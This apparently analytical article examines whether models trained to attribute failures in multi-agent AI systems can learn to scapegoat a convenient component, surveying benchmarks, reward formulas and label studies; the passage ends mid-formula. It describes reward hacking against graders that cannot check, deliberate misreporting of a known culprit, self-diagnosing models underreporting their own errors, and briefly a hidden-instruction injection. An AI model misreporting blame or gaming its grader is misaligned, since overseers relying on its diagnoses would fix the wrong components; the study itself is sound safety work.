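# Can models trained to assign blame learn to scapegoat a convenient component?

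## What blame-assigning models do and what scapegoating would mean

Failure attribution means finding which part of a system caused a failure. People used to do it by reading logs. Researchers now want language models to do it, partly because the failing systems are themselves made of language models. In these systems, several *agents*, each a model with its own instructions and tools, pass work to one another until one returns an answer. A single run can leave dozens of steps to read. A *blame-assigner* is a model that reads the record of a failed run and names the component or step at fault. The component can be an agent, a tool, an outside service or a human operator.

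Some blame-assigning models are general models that are given only a prompt (*zero-shot judges*). Developers train others on failed runs in which the component at fault is already labeled, and reward them for naming it. This training should teach a model to find mistakes, but it could also teach the model to name whichever component is easiest or most rewarding to blame. Test scores may not show which it has learned.

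### One failed run

For example, a user might ask a system of four agents by what percentage a town's population grew between the 2010 and 2020 censuses. The planner splits the question into two look-ups and a calculation. The retriever finds the right figure for 2020 but returns a 2015 estimate instead of the 2010 count. The coder writes a program that correctly computes the percentage from these figures. The checker finds nothing odd in the result and approves it, so the system gives a wrong answer. A blame-assigner receives the question, the log and the fact that the run failed, and has to name the agent and step responsible, in this case the retriever at step 2.

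Identifying the step that caused a failure gets harder as logs grow. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted twelve models on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed multi-agent runs. The best score for identifying the labelled step was 52% on the short logs, which average nine steps, and 39% on the long ones, which average 29. Naming the right agent is easier, since one agent may act many times in a run, and the best score for that on the long logs was 82%.

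*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gave 13 newer models a more practical test using 62 failed runs. Each model chose one step and proposed a corrected action, which the researchers then carried out. The best model, xAI's Grok 4.7, raised the failing agent's success rate by 51 percentage points. Every model failed to repair the same five runs.

### The decisive error

Who&When also supplied the definition of fault that much later work adopts, including Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, who trained a blame-assigner on it. It rests on a counterfactual. Write τ for the recorded run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. An *intervention* at component i and step t replaces what i did at t with a correct action and lets the system carry on from there. Call the new run τ(i,t). An *indicator* Δ then records whether the correction rescued the run:

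Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0.

More than one pair (i,t) may pass this test. The *decisive error* is the pair with the smallest t, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success.

In the census example, correcting the retriever would make the run succeed. Correcting the checker would too, provided that a rejection would have sent the retriever back for the proper figure. Both therefore qualify for blame, and the rule picks the retriever because it acted first. This convention is open to dispute, since the checker exists to catch this kind of error. A model that learns the convention perfectly will almost never blame a checker, because a checker that fails has nearly always missed an earlier component's error.

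The definition has two further weaknesses. First, sometimes no pair satisfies it. If the retriever brings back the wrong figure and the coder independently divides by the wrong number, fixing either error leaves the other, so the run has no decisive error. Second, the definition depends heavily on what "correct" means. A planner with enough foresight could have told the retriever to accept only census counts rather than estimates, which would have made the run succeed from step 1, even though the planner made no mistake. Unless the correction stays small and local, the earliest-error rule pushes blame towards whichever agent acts first.

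### Where the labels come from

The oldest source of labels is human annotation, in which people read the log and mark the responsible agent and step, as they did for Who&When. Annotators have to imagine how the run would have gone if that step had been different, instead of rerunning it with the change. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that people cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it by reading a finished transcript. Annotators also disagree, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) challenges the assumption that each failure has one determinate culprit.

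Replay tests a counterfactual by changing a step and rerunning the task. In AgenTracer, a second model, the analyser, receives the log, the error messages and the right answer. Starting from the first step, it proposes a minimal correction, the system reruns everything that follows, and the search stops at the first step whose correction produces a success. This is better evidence than reading the log alone, but agents behave partly at random, so a rerun can succeed by chance. Canale and Soulis restored their failed runs at a random step and let the agent repeat its original action. With nothing corrected, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A search that stops at the first successful rerun will therefore sometimes blame a step because of a chance success, and because it starts at the beginning, it will mostly blame early steps in this way. A restored run can also differ from the original.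 Pakhomov and Nijkamp took 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and saving it removed every divergence. The final grade never changed in this test, which involved no language model, so how much such divergence distorts real labels remains unmeasured.

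Fault injection starts instead with a run that succeeded. The experimenter corrupts one step and keeps the result if the run now fails, so it is certain which step caused the failure. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to Who&When, replays a successful run exactly up to the chosen step and only then inserts the error, so the earlier steps cannot change. According to *ReCast* (2026), which trains on these data, the benchmark holds 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. These failures are artificial, however. The experimenter decides how often each component fails, so the proportions in the data may not resemble those in real use, and inserted errors can leave traces that natural ones lack.

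### Fault with several contributors

All three methods usually output a single name, but many failures have several contributors. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) offers a graded measure that dates from 2004. A cause's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before changing that cause alone would have changed the outcome. Anything that was not a cause gets 0. In an election with eleven voters that the winner takes 6–5, any one of the six could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the winner takes it 11–0, five others would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

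In the census run, the failure required both the retriever's error and the checker's oversight. Correcting either would have prevented it, so both have a degree of 1. If the coder also divides wrongly, the retriever and coder each have a degree of 1/2, because correcting one's error would prevent the failure only if the other's were corrected too. The decisive-error rule then identifies neither of them, while the graded measure still counts both.

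These degrees do not sum to a fixed total. Six voters with a degree of 1 add up to 6, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the measure does not behave like a probability. The usual way to get shares that sum to the whole is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each participant adds over every possible combination of the others. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, shows why replaying one step at a time falls short when two steps cause a failure only jointly. If the other step is held at its error, each step looks fully to blame, and the total comes to about twice what it should. Each looks nearly irrelevant if the other is allowed to vary. On an artificial three-step system with a known answer, Shah's Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two faulty steps and about zero for the third, for a total of 0.909 against a true 0.91. This test validates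 the arithmetic but does not cover real agent failures.

Every rule for sharing blame can give odd results. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proves that the Shapley value can assign an agent more blame after the agent improves, and that the related Banzhaf index can assign more total blame than there was loss to explain. So "the true fault share" always means the share under some stated rule. In the single-name task, the rule is to blame whichever component made the decisive error, and a fair accusation of scapegoating has to use that rule throughout.

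### Blame share and fault share

A component's *fault share* is the fraction of failures that it really caused. Its *blame share* is the fraction for which the blame-assigner names it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four agents fail 100 times and that careful replay traces each failure to one of them. In 60 runs the log settles the matter, and the blame-assigner gets all of these right. In the other 40 the log would fit any of the four, and it names the retriever every time. If guilt falls in the same proportions in both groups, the shares come out like this:

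| Component | Fault share | Blame share |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 20% | 12% |
| Retriever | 40% | 64% |
| Coder | 25% | 15% |
| Checker | 15% | 9% |

The retriever's share of the blame is 24 points higher than its share of the errors. Such an excess is *scapegoating* only if it exists because training rewarded it. *Verifying the Verifiers*, a study of models that sort failures on a programming benchmark, found that weaker models too often blamed a defect in the task when the agent had failed. This is a bias, but the finding doesn't link it to a reward for blaming the task. Showing scapegoating would require comparing a model before and after training, or training it under two different rewards. Matching shares also don't prove that a model assigns blame correctly. It could blame the coder for ten of the retriever's errors and the retriever for ten of the coder's, and the table would show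 no excess.

Training could produce an excess in at least four ways. The mildest is a *default guess*, as in the 40 unclear runs above. The retriever is the most likely cause, so a model that must give one name does best by naming it, but that answer leaves out the doubt. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten in which one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but relative to what they knew, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A model assigning blame from an uninformative log is in a similar position, but it can't express divided blame if it can give only one name. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose *Blackstone consistency*, the principle that no agent should receive more blame merely because the evidence about the agents is incomplete. Default guessing breaks this principle, which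 is named after the jurist's maxim that ten guilty persons should escape sooner than one innocent suffer.

*Imitation of biased labels* can happen even when the evidence is complete. If annotators tend to blame the coder because error messages are easy to notice, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and its biased answers will count as correct on a test set labeled by the same annotators. The model may never learn to recognize a mistake. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that models fine-tuned on one benchmark's labels had learned such a *cue*, a surface feature of the log that predicts the label without showing the mistake. When the cue moved, the models named the wrong step.

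When the reward comes from a grader's opinion instead of a label, a blame-assigning model can learn to *exploit a grader that cannot check* its diagnoses. For example, the grader might be a language model that scores each diagnosis for plausibility but cannot rerun anything. It would give "The retriever relied on an incomplete source" a decent score on almost any run, because it could not refute the claim. The blame-assigner could then score well by learning which accusations the grader accepts, without working out which component was at fault. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high training reward by a route the designers did not intend.

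*Deliberate misreporting* also requires that the model detect the retriever's error and name the coder anyway because that answer has brought more reward. Answers alone cannot show this, so the evidence has to come from inside the model or from changing how the answer is rewarded. Zheng and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the failing step. For one small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe found the labelled step in 48% of the short logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14%. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, which suggests more concealment than the experiment supports. Nobody had trained these models to assign blame, so no reward for doing so could have taught them to hide the culprit. The probe also learned from labels and may have picked up cues. When the experimenters strengthened the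 link between the parts of the network that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer, accuracy rose to 30%. Evidently, a model can hold useful information about the culprit and leave it out of its answer without anything resembling a motive.

### What makes a component convenient

The retriever in the table attracted blame because it was often at fault, which is a good reason to suspect it. That history becomes a problem when it replaces evidence. A component can also attract blame for reasons less related to fault, such as visibility. When a coder's program crashes, the block of red text is easier to notice than the fluent paragraph a planner writes after misreading a question. Shah describes a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to pay a refund, decides to pay it, pays it and writes a polite confirmation. The payment stands out, but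 the agent decided to make it one step earlier.

The component that acts last is also a convenient one to blame, at least for matching labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that a rule that always names the final step, without reading the run, agreed with the labels in 67% to 96% of cases on the data they examined. But the rule is a poor guide to repair. When Canale and Soulis forced one strong model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, to place its correction at the last step, the gain in success fell from 45 points to 28.

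A component may also be convenient to blame because it leaves little evidence that could clear it. An agent that writes out its reasons leaves such evidence in the log, but a search service leaves only a list of results, and a human operator may leave only a click. Other components are convenient because they are quick to fix. Adjusting the retriever's search settings might take an afternoon, whereas rethinking how the planner divides up questions could take weeks, so developers may prefer the first diagnosis. If their approval feeds into the reward, the model is trained on that preference too. Even an honest test of repairs slightly favors easy fixes. ReplayRCA credits a correction that works, and notes that this correction need not fall on the earliest cause.

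### What follows from a wrong name

Developers and automated systems act on these diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues fed the output of their trained blame-assigner back to existing multi-agent systems and reported performance gains of 4.8% to 14.2%. In their survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a closed loop in which a system diagnoses its own failures and reorganises itself accordingly. They warn that improvement lacks direction if the diagnosis is unreliable. Such a loop may not include a person who checks the diagnosis.

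Given the shares in the table, the retriever would receive 64 of every 100 repairs. In 24 of those 64 cases, the retriever had worked correctly, and another agent's fault would remain unfixed.

A misplaced repair can also do damage. In one of the ReplayRCA runs, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries failed because its e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the e-mail. The agent succeeded in all five continuations with seven of the rewritten versions, and in four of five with the other two. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of five when left to repeat its original refund. Five continuations of one run are a small sample, but it is clear enough that the correction broke something that had been right. Retraining the wrong component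 carries the same risk into every later run, including those the component used to get right.

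## Theory: when the training reward pays for blaming the wrong component

The simplest reward for a blame-assigning model pays one point when its answer matches the label on a failed run and nothing otherwise. If the model reads a log x and names component c, its expected reward is the probability that c is the label, given that log:

E[reward | x, c] = P(label = c | x).

To maximize its average reward, the model has to name the component most likely to be labeled the culprit, given the log. That component may not be the actual culprit, because the evidence in the log may be inconclusive or the label may be wrong.

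### Guessing when the log is unclear

This example uses the same four agents as the census example, with new invented fault shares. The planner causes 40% of failures, the retriever 30%, the coder 20% and the checker 10%. All labels are correct. In half of all failures, the log shows which agent was at fault. In the other half, it fits all four equally well, so the fault shares are the only guide.

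A good model gets the settled half of the cases right, which gives it 50 points of accuracy. If it names the planner in every unsettled case, it is right in 40% of them, which adds 20 points for a total of 70%. If it instead guesses in proportion to fault, naming the planner in 40% of unsettled cases, the retriever in 30% and so on, it is right in 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of them, which adds 15 points for a total of 65%.

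| | Fault share | Blame share if the model always guesses the planner | Blame share if it guesses in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Retriever | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Coder | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Checker | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| *Accuracy* | | *70%* | *65%* |

The reward is therefore five points higher when the model blames the planner 30 points more often than the planner is at fault. Every error the model makes is a false accusation of the planner. In general, if the log is enough to identify the culprit in a fraction s of failures, and the most likely culprit causes a fraction p of all failures, the excess blame is (1 − s)(1 − p), which is also the model's error rate.

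Even if the planner is at fault in 26% of failures and the other three components in 25%, 25% and 24%, a model maximizes its expected reward by naming the planner in every unsettled case, which raises the planner's share of the blame to 63%. The model has no reason to abstain, because a wrong name isn't penalized and an abstention earns nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues more generally that rewards for correctness can encourage guessing, and adds a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.

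Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, proved a version of this result for two-class classifiers. They assume that each feature follows a bell curve whose center depends on the class. The best possible classifier then over-predicts the more common class, and does so more strongly as the curves move closer together. If one class makes up 75% of cases and the centers are half a standard deviation apart, by their formula the classifier predicts that class about 99% of the time. Any correction of this bias lowers accuracy. They also found an avoidable bias, which arises when training data are scarce and gradient descent puts too much weight on weakly predictive features. If more of those features point to one class, the classifier over-predicts it even when both classes are equally common. In a failure log, scattered retries and minor warnings could point to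 one component in this way.

The usual training method tends towards the answer with the highest expected reward, though it is not guaranteed to find it. Zhang and colleagues trained AgenTracer with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same log and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the model starts by naming each component in proportion to its share of the fault. Over many unsettled logs, its average reward is 0.30. Naming the planner yields 0.40, naming the retriever yields the average, and naming either of the other two yields less. Training makes the model name the planner more often, which raises the average, so naming the retriever then falls below average too. GRPO also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of rewards within the group, which gives rare successes extra weight. With these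 fault shares, the model still comes to favour the planner, but when the shares are nearly equal, the division can keep its guesses spread out. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty training rewards, that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

A similar problem arises in medical diagnosis, where fever with pain in the lower right abdomen may mean appendicitis or a kidney stone. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* that a reward for a single correct answer teaches a model to repeat the dominant diagnosis and drop the other. They trained models on patient descriptions that each fit several conditions. When they drew three diagnoses from a model trained to give single answers, only 62% were distinct. A model trained to list three possibilities gave distinct ones every time and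 covered more of the correct conditions, but its first answer was right in 42% of cases, against 50% for the single-answer model. As in the table, the wider spread of answers somewhat reduced accuracy when naming a single cause.

Whether a log is unsettled depends on the reader as well as the log. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in long agent runs. Two independent annotators agreed well on the step (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Yet the best of six large models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found it in only 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A model may therefore be unable to settle a log that people can, especially early in training, when a default guess earns reward and the model hasn't yet learned to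 recognize mistakes.

### Copying the annotators' habits

Now suppose every log is clear but some labels are wrong. The fault shares stay at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, but the annotators blame the planner for a third of the retriever's faults. This makes 10 of every 100 labels wrong, so a model that always names the component at fault scores 90%.

A model that copies the annotators' habit can score 100% if something in the log predicts their mistakes. For example, they might blame the planner whenever its instructions mention the source that the retriever later misread. The model would then blame the planner for 50% of failures instead of 40%, and would misattribute 10% of all failures despite its perfect score.

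The result reverses if the annotators pick the third at random, because the model then can't tell which of the retriever's faults they will mislabel. Naming the retriever matches two thirds of the labels on those faults and naming the planner matches one third, so the truthful answer still gets the highest reward. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) proved a more general result in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. If a perfect classifier exists, label errors depend only on the true class, and the correct label is more common within each class than any particular wrong one, then the classifier that best matches the faulty labels is the truthful one.

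Each of these conditions can fail in failure attribution. The log-dependent habit violates the second. The third fails when annotators randomly mislabel 60% of the retriever's faults as the planner's. A truthful model then scores 82% against their labels, while one that blames the planner for all of the retriever's faults scores 88%.

When logs are unclear, the first condition fails, and even random labeling errors can make the wrong component the default. Suppose the retriever causes 36% of failures and the planner 34%, and the annotators again blame the planner for a third of the retriever's failures. The labels then name the planner in 46% of failures and the retriever in 24%. When a log doesn't show which component failed, the model earns more reward on average by naming the planner, even though the retriever is the more likely cause.

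Experiments on other tasks support the distinction between random and patterned errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after its trainers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Consistent mistakes do more damage. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) report that real annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12% on translating questions into database queries, and that training on entirely wrong answers lowered it by 8–10% on mathematics. They also found that the supposedly all-wrong labels in earlier, more reassuring experiments included many correct ones. These losses show that bad labels make models less accurate, but not that the models learned the annotators' particular habits.

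### Partial credit for a nearby step

The reward that Zhang and colleagues published for AgenTracer is more forgiving than simple matching. For a predicted step t̂ and a labeled step t*, it is

R = F · [λ · exp(−(t̂ − t*)² / 2σ²) + (1 − λ) · A].

F is 1 if the model lays out its reasoning and answer in the required format and 0 otherwise, so a badly formatted answer gets no reward. A is 1 if the model names the right agent and 0 if it names a wrong one. The remaining term scores the step with a Gaussian curve, which gives 1 for the correct step and less the further off the model is. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which weights step and agent equally, and σ to 1. With these settings, an answer that is off by one step gets 0.61 of the step reward, off by two gets 0.14, and off by three gets 0.01. They argue that partial credit smooths the reward and stabilizes training.

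The step reward can also favor a wrong answer when the model is unsure. Suppose the log shows that the error is at step 5 or step 7, with equal probability, and rules out step 6. Naming either step 5 or step 7 earns an expected step reward of ½ × (1 + 0.14) = 0.57. Naming step 6 earns 0.61 wherever the error is, so the model maximizes its expected step reward by blaming a step that the log rules out.

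This happens only in a narrow range. Once the evidence favors one of the two steps by more than about 55 to 45, naming that step earns more. The agent term also protects whoever acted at step 6. Suppose the retriever acted at step 5, the checker at step 6 and the coder at step 7. These are the total rewards:

| Answer | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Retriever, step 5 | 0.53 |
| Checker, step 6 | 0.30 |
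| Retriever, step 6 | 0.55 |

The last answer blames the retriever for step 6, but the checker acted at that step. The answer still earns the highest reward because the formula scores the agent and the step separately, without testing whether that agent acted at that step.

These figures follow from the formula, and nobody has observed them in the trained model. AgenTracer's published scores are higher than those of much larger models on most of the tests, but they count only exact hits, so they don't show where its misses fall.

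Partial credit can also reward a model for blaming a symptom. Rahman and colleagues found that one wrong step made the next about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, and that invalid actions, the most common mistakes, mostly resulted from earlier errors. A model that names a conspicuous symptom one step after the decisive error still earns 0.61 of the step reward, plus the full agent reward if the same agent made both mistakes.

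*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that rewarded near misses while training two small models to add and subtract decimals. The grader accepted any answer within a set relative error of the right one. The models improved at first, then stalled below the level they reached with an exact grader. By about the 50th training update, the grader accepted almost everything, so its rewards no longer separated good answers from bad. Tolerance on only one side of the right answer did more harm, although it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. AgenTracer's reward is less exposed to this problem because it is higher for an exact hit than for a near miss, so a model that can locate the error scores best by naming it exactly.

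### When a grader judges the accusation

Developers who lack labels can have another language model score each diagnosis. The expected reward is then the probability that the grader accepts the accusation. The grader accepts a false accusation with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a true one with probability ρ⁻. If these rates are the same for every component, the expected reward is higher for a true accusation than for a false one by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. As long as J is above zero, honest answers receive the highest expected reward, and the grader's mistakes mainly slow learning.

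The conclusion changes if the error rates depend on who is accused. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the incomplete source, that a grader accepts 90% of accusations against the retriever, true or false. For the other three agents, it accepts 80% of true accusations and 10% of false ones. If the retriever is at fault in 30% of cases, as before, a truthful model receives an average reward of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.83, while a model that always blames the retriever receives 0.90. This incentive is stronger than the one behind the default guess because it rewards blaming the retriever even when the planner's fault is clear from the log.

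A model can learn to scapegoat a component only if it sometimes blames that component during training and is rewarded for it. Egashira and colleagues studied this condition with a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word or phrase. The outcome depended on how often the model already used the phrase and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Models stopped using rare phrases that accompanied worse answers, but used common ones more. When the grader accepted any answer containing "python", the models learned to write code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% in the case that Gupta and Joshi cite. Blaming the retriever would count as common in this sense, because a truthful blame-assigner already does it in 30% of failures.

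Economists have long studied how to pay for work that the payer cannot inspect. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply the economists' models to a supervising agent that cannot easily verify the reports of the agents below it. In their simplest example, a mine owner cannot see how hard a miner works, so a fixed wage encourages idleness and a bonus for gold restores effort. The equivalent here would be to reward a diagnosis when the repair it recommends works. The paper is mainly concerned with agents that have acquired their own goals, but the retriever example requires only a higher reward for naming one particular component.

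When a model diagnoses its own mistakes, the reward can favor blaming nobody. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to carry out tasks and then list the faulty steps in its own runs. Each error it lists lowers the reward for that step. If the diagnoses were also trained to raise this reward, the model could learn to report fewer errors, so the reinforcement-learning update excludes the diagnosis text. Both roles still share the same weights, so training on actions could change the diagnoses indirectly. The model must also quote each step it blames, and the system checks the quotation against the log. This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation from a step that was not at fault would pass.

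### When engineers inspect only what the model blames

Once a model that assigns blame is in use, its outputs can influence its future training data. Suppose engineers inspect only the component that the model blames. If they find that it caused the failure, they add the case to the training set with that label. If they find that it didn't, they close the case without looking further, and the actual cause is never added to the training set.

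In the unsettled failures, the planner is at fault 40% of the time, the retriever 30%, the coder 20% and the checker 10%. If a model begins by guessing in those proportions, the engineers confirm its accusations against each component at the same rates. The confirmed accusations become the new labels, so the planner receives 0.16 / 0.30 = 53% of them. If the model retrains on these labels alone and guesses in the new proportions, the planner's share rises to 64% in the next batch and 72% in the one after that. Every label is correct, but the planner is overrepresented because its failures are more likely to be labeled.

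Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved where such a process ends in a closely related setting. Predictive policing systems use crime records to decide where to send officers, who then add new records from the places they visit. In the paper's simplest model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn holds a ball for every recorded crime, colored by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that color is added. When the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually visits the area with the higher rate every time. When the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the system never learns that the areas are alike.

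Crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the officer goes, weaken the effect but don't end it. In simulations based on drug-crime data from Oakland, the correct split between the two areas with the most recorded incidents was 56.7% to 43.3%. When the model used only crimes that officers discovered, it sent everyone to the first area. Giving equal weight to residents' reports brought the split closer to the correct one, but it was still wrong. The urn settled at the true ratio when the system discarded discoveries in proportion to the attention an area received. For example, if officers spend 90% of their visits in one area, the system drops 90% of the crimes they discover there.

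The analogy is imperfect because the urn contains only counts, whereas a blame-assigner also reads the log. In a settled failure, the model names the true culprit and the inspection confirms it, so these cases add labels in the right proportions, much as residents' reports do. But a blame-assigner could also do worse than the urn. The urn keeps sampling both areas for a long time, which lets the area with more crime become dominant. A model that has learned to name the retriever in every unsettled case prompts no inspections of the planner in those cases, so it can keep blaming the retriever even if the planner is more often at fault. Discarding records can't correct this, because those cases produce no records of the planner to keep.

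A closed loop can avoid this restriction on its evidence. Zhu and colleagues' system also learns from its own diagnoses, but it diagnoses successful runs as well as failed ones. It sets the penalty for each type of error by comparing successes and failures on the same task. The outcome of a run is known regardless of which step is blamed, so an error type that appears as often in successes as in failures should end up with little or no penalty.

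### When truthful blame earns the most

A model has no reason to guess a default component when the log shows which one caused the failure. In the first example, raising the proportion of failures whose cause is clear from the log from 50% to 90% would reduce the planner's excess blame from 30 points to 6. Correct labels remove the reason to copy annotators' mistakes. Both are needed, because the default guess arose with perfect labels and the copied habit arose with perfectly clear logs. When the logs are clear and the labels are correct, only the truthful answer earns the full reward, under both simple matching and AgenTracer's formula.

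Checking only some accusations can remove the incentive to scapegoat. Suppose developers replay a random sample of the cases judged by the grader that accepts 90% of accusations against the retriever, and replace its verdicts with the true ones. When the planner is at fault, naming the planner earns more reward on average than naming the retriever if developers check more than one accusation in eleven. But replay can pass a false accusation by chance. If this happened at the 27.7% rate of chance successes that Canale and Soulis found, the threshold would rise to about one in eight.

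Real training may need more checking than this arithmetic suggests. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty grader with a perfect one for some updates. Using the perfect grader once every ten updates mostly fixed the cases in which learning had stalled. In the "python" case, where the rewarded behavior displaced correct work, they needed it every second update. A false accusation resembles the "python" case, because a model that can name only one component can't blame the retriever and still identify the planner.

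Replay also doesn't stop the model from blaming the planner by default. If the log fits all four agents equally well, the planner is still the most likely source of the failure, so a reward for successful repairs will favor trying to repair the planner first.

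## Studies of the labels: who gets blamed in the training data

A model trained on labels can learn their errors, especially errors that follow a pattern. Researchers have looked for such patterns by comparing annotators, rerunning failed tasks, and checking how well a rule that doesn't use the log predicts the label.

### How far experts agree

The three experts who labeled Who&When were unsure of 15–30% of their labels, but the benchmark still records one agent and one step for every run.

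*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark that preserves disagreement among its annotators. Three annotators, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. For each one, they explained why and wrote what the agent should have done instead. Of the marked steps, 56.1% were marked by only one annotator, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three. Disagreement between pairs of annotators reached about 60%. Some of it came from different ideas of a good strategy. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it is acceptable to start by writing code.

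These figures probably overstate the disagreement about the decisive error. The annotators could mark as many steps as they liked, so one who flags every small slip will mark many steps that the others don't, even if all three agree on the worst mistake. When Rahman and colleagues asked only for the first mistake, their annotators agreed well. People agree even more closely on coarser questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.93 between people judging whether a coding failure came from the agent or from a defect in the task.

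Disagreement between annotators matters most for scapegoating if one tends to blame planning and another tends to blame tools, because how often each component is blamed in the training set then depends on who labeled which run. MP-Bench's agreement rates measure agreement on steps, so they don't show whether any annotator tended to blame a particular agent.

An annotator who knows that a run failed may also blame something that happens in successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point to MAST, a list of 14 types of failure drawn from 150 logs. According to MAST, verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". A checker that skips a test is easy to blame after a failure, but if checkers skip tests about as often in successful runs, the skipped test is weak evidence of why this run failed.

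### Whether the labeled step changed the outcome

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared labels with a measurement. They restarted a coding agent many times from different points in its failed runs and counted how often it went on to succeed. Write V(t) for the agent's chance of success after step t. The loss at that step is

Δ(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t).

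If the agent has a 60% chance of success before it edits the wrong file and a 10% chance afterwards, the edit lowers its chance by 50 percentage points. In a failed run, these reductions add up to the agent's chance of success at the start, so dividing each one by that starting chance gives shares of responsibility that sum to one.

Four OpenAI models then labeled the first mistake in 47 failed runs, producing 162 labels and 26 answers of "no mistake". At 66% of the labeled steps, the measured chance of success did not drop. Forty-three labels came after the agent's chance of recovering was already below 15%, with 95% confidence. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop, but this count is less certain because the researchers confirmed the largest drop with extra restarts in only 13 runs.

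Human labels had the same weakness. A software engineer labeled some of the same runs. The researchers tested 10 of the labeled steps, and the chance of success did not drop at 5 of them. The engineer was much better at recognizing when nothing had gone wrong, and reported a mistake in only 1 of 10 successful runs. The two newest models each reported a mistake in 8 of the 10.

A step with no measured loss can still contain a mistake, because V(t) reflects how this agent usually behaves. If the agent misreads a certain kind of file every time, its chance of success is already near zero before it opens the file, so the misreading produces no measured loss. Correcting it would still make the run succeed, so it is the decisive error. Shen and colleagues limited this problem by choosing tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, but such cases can still arise partway through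 a run. They also used as few as 16 restarts on each side of a label, which is too few to detect small losses reliably.

The labels were nevertheless a poor guide for choosing where to restart the agent. Restarting it at the point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting it at the point a model had labeled brought no gain, with changes of −8 to −3 points.

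### Whether a successful repair proves fault

Labels made by replay may still be wrong, even though they depend on whether the corrected run succeeds or fails. A corrector that knows the answer may be able to rescue a run at a step that contained no mistake.

*HPFA* (2026), a method for finding faulty steps in a model's reasoning, accepts any replacement that leads to success. In the census example, the planner's instructions at step 1 were sound, but a corrector that knows the answer could add the correct 2010 count to them, so that the retriever's later mistake no longer matters. The run would succeed, and replay would label the planner as the culprit.

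This adds to the bias towards early steps that chance successes give AgenTracer's search, and both problems grow with the length of the log. Suppose that replacing a sound step rescues the run with probability q, either because the replacement contains extra information or because the rerun is lucky. If the real error is at step t, and the chances at different steps are independent, the probability that the search stops at a sound step first is

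1 − (1 − q)^(t − 1).

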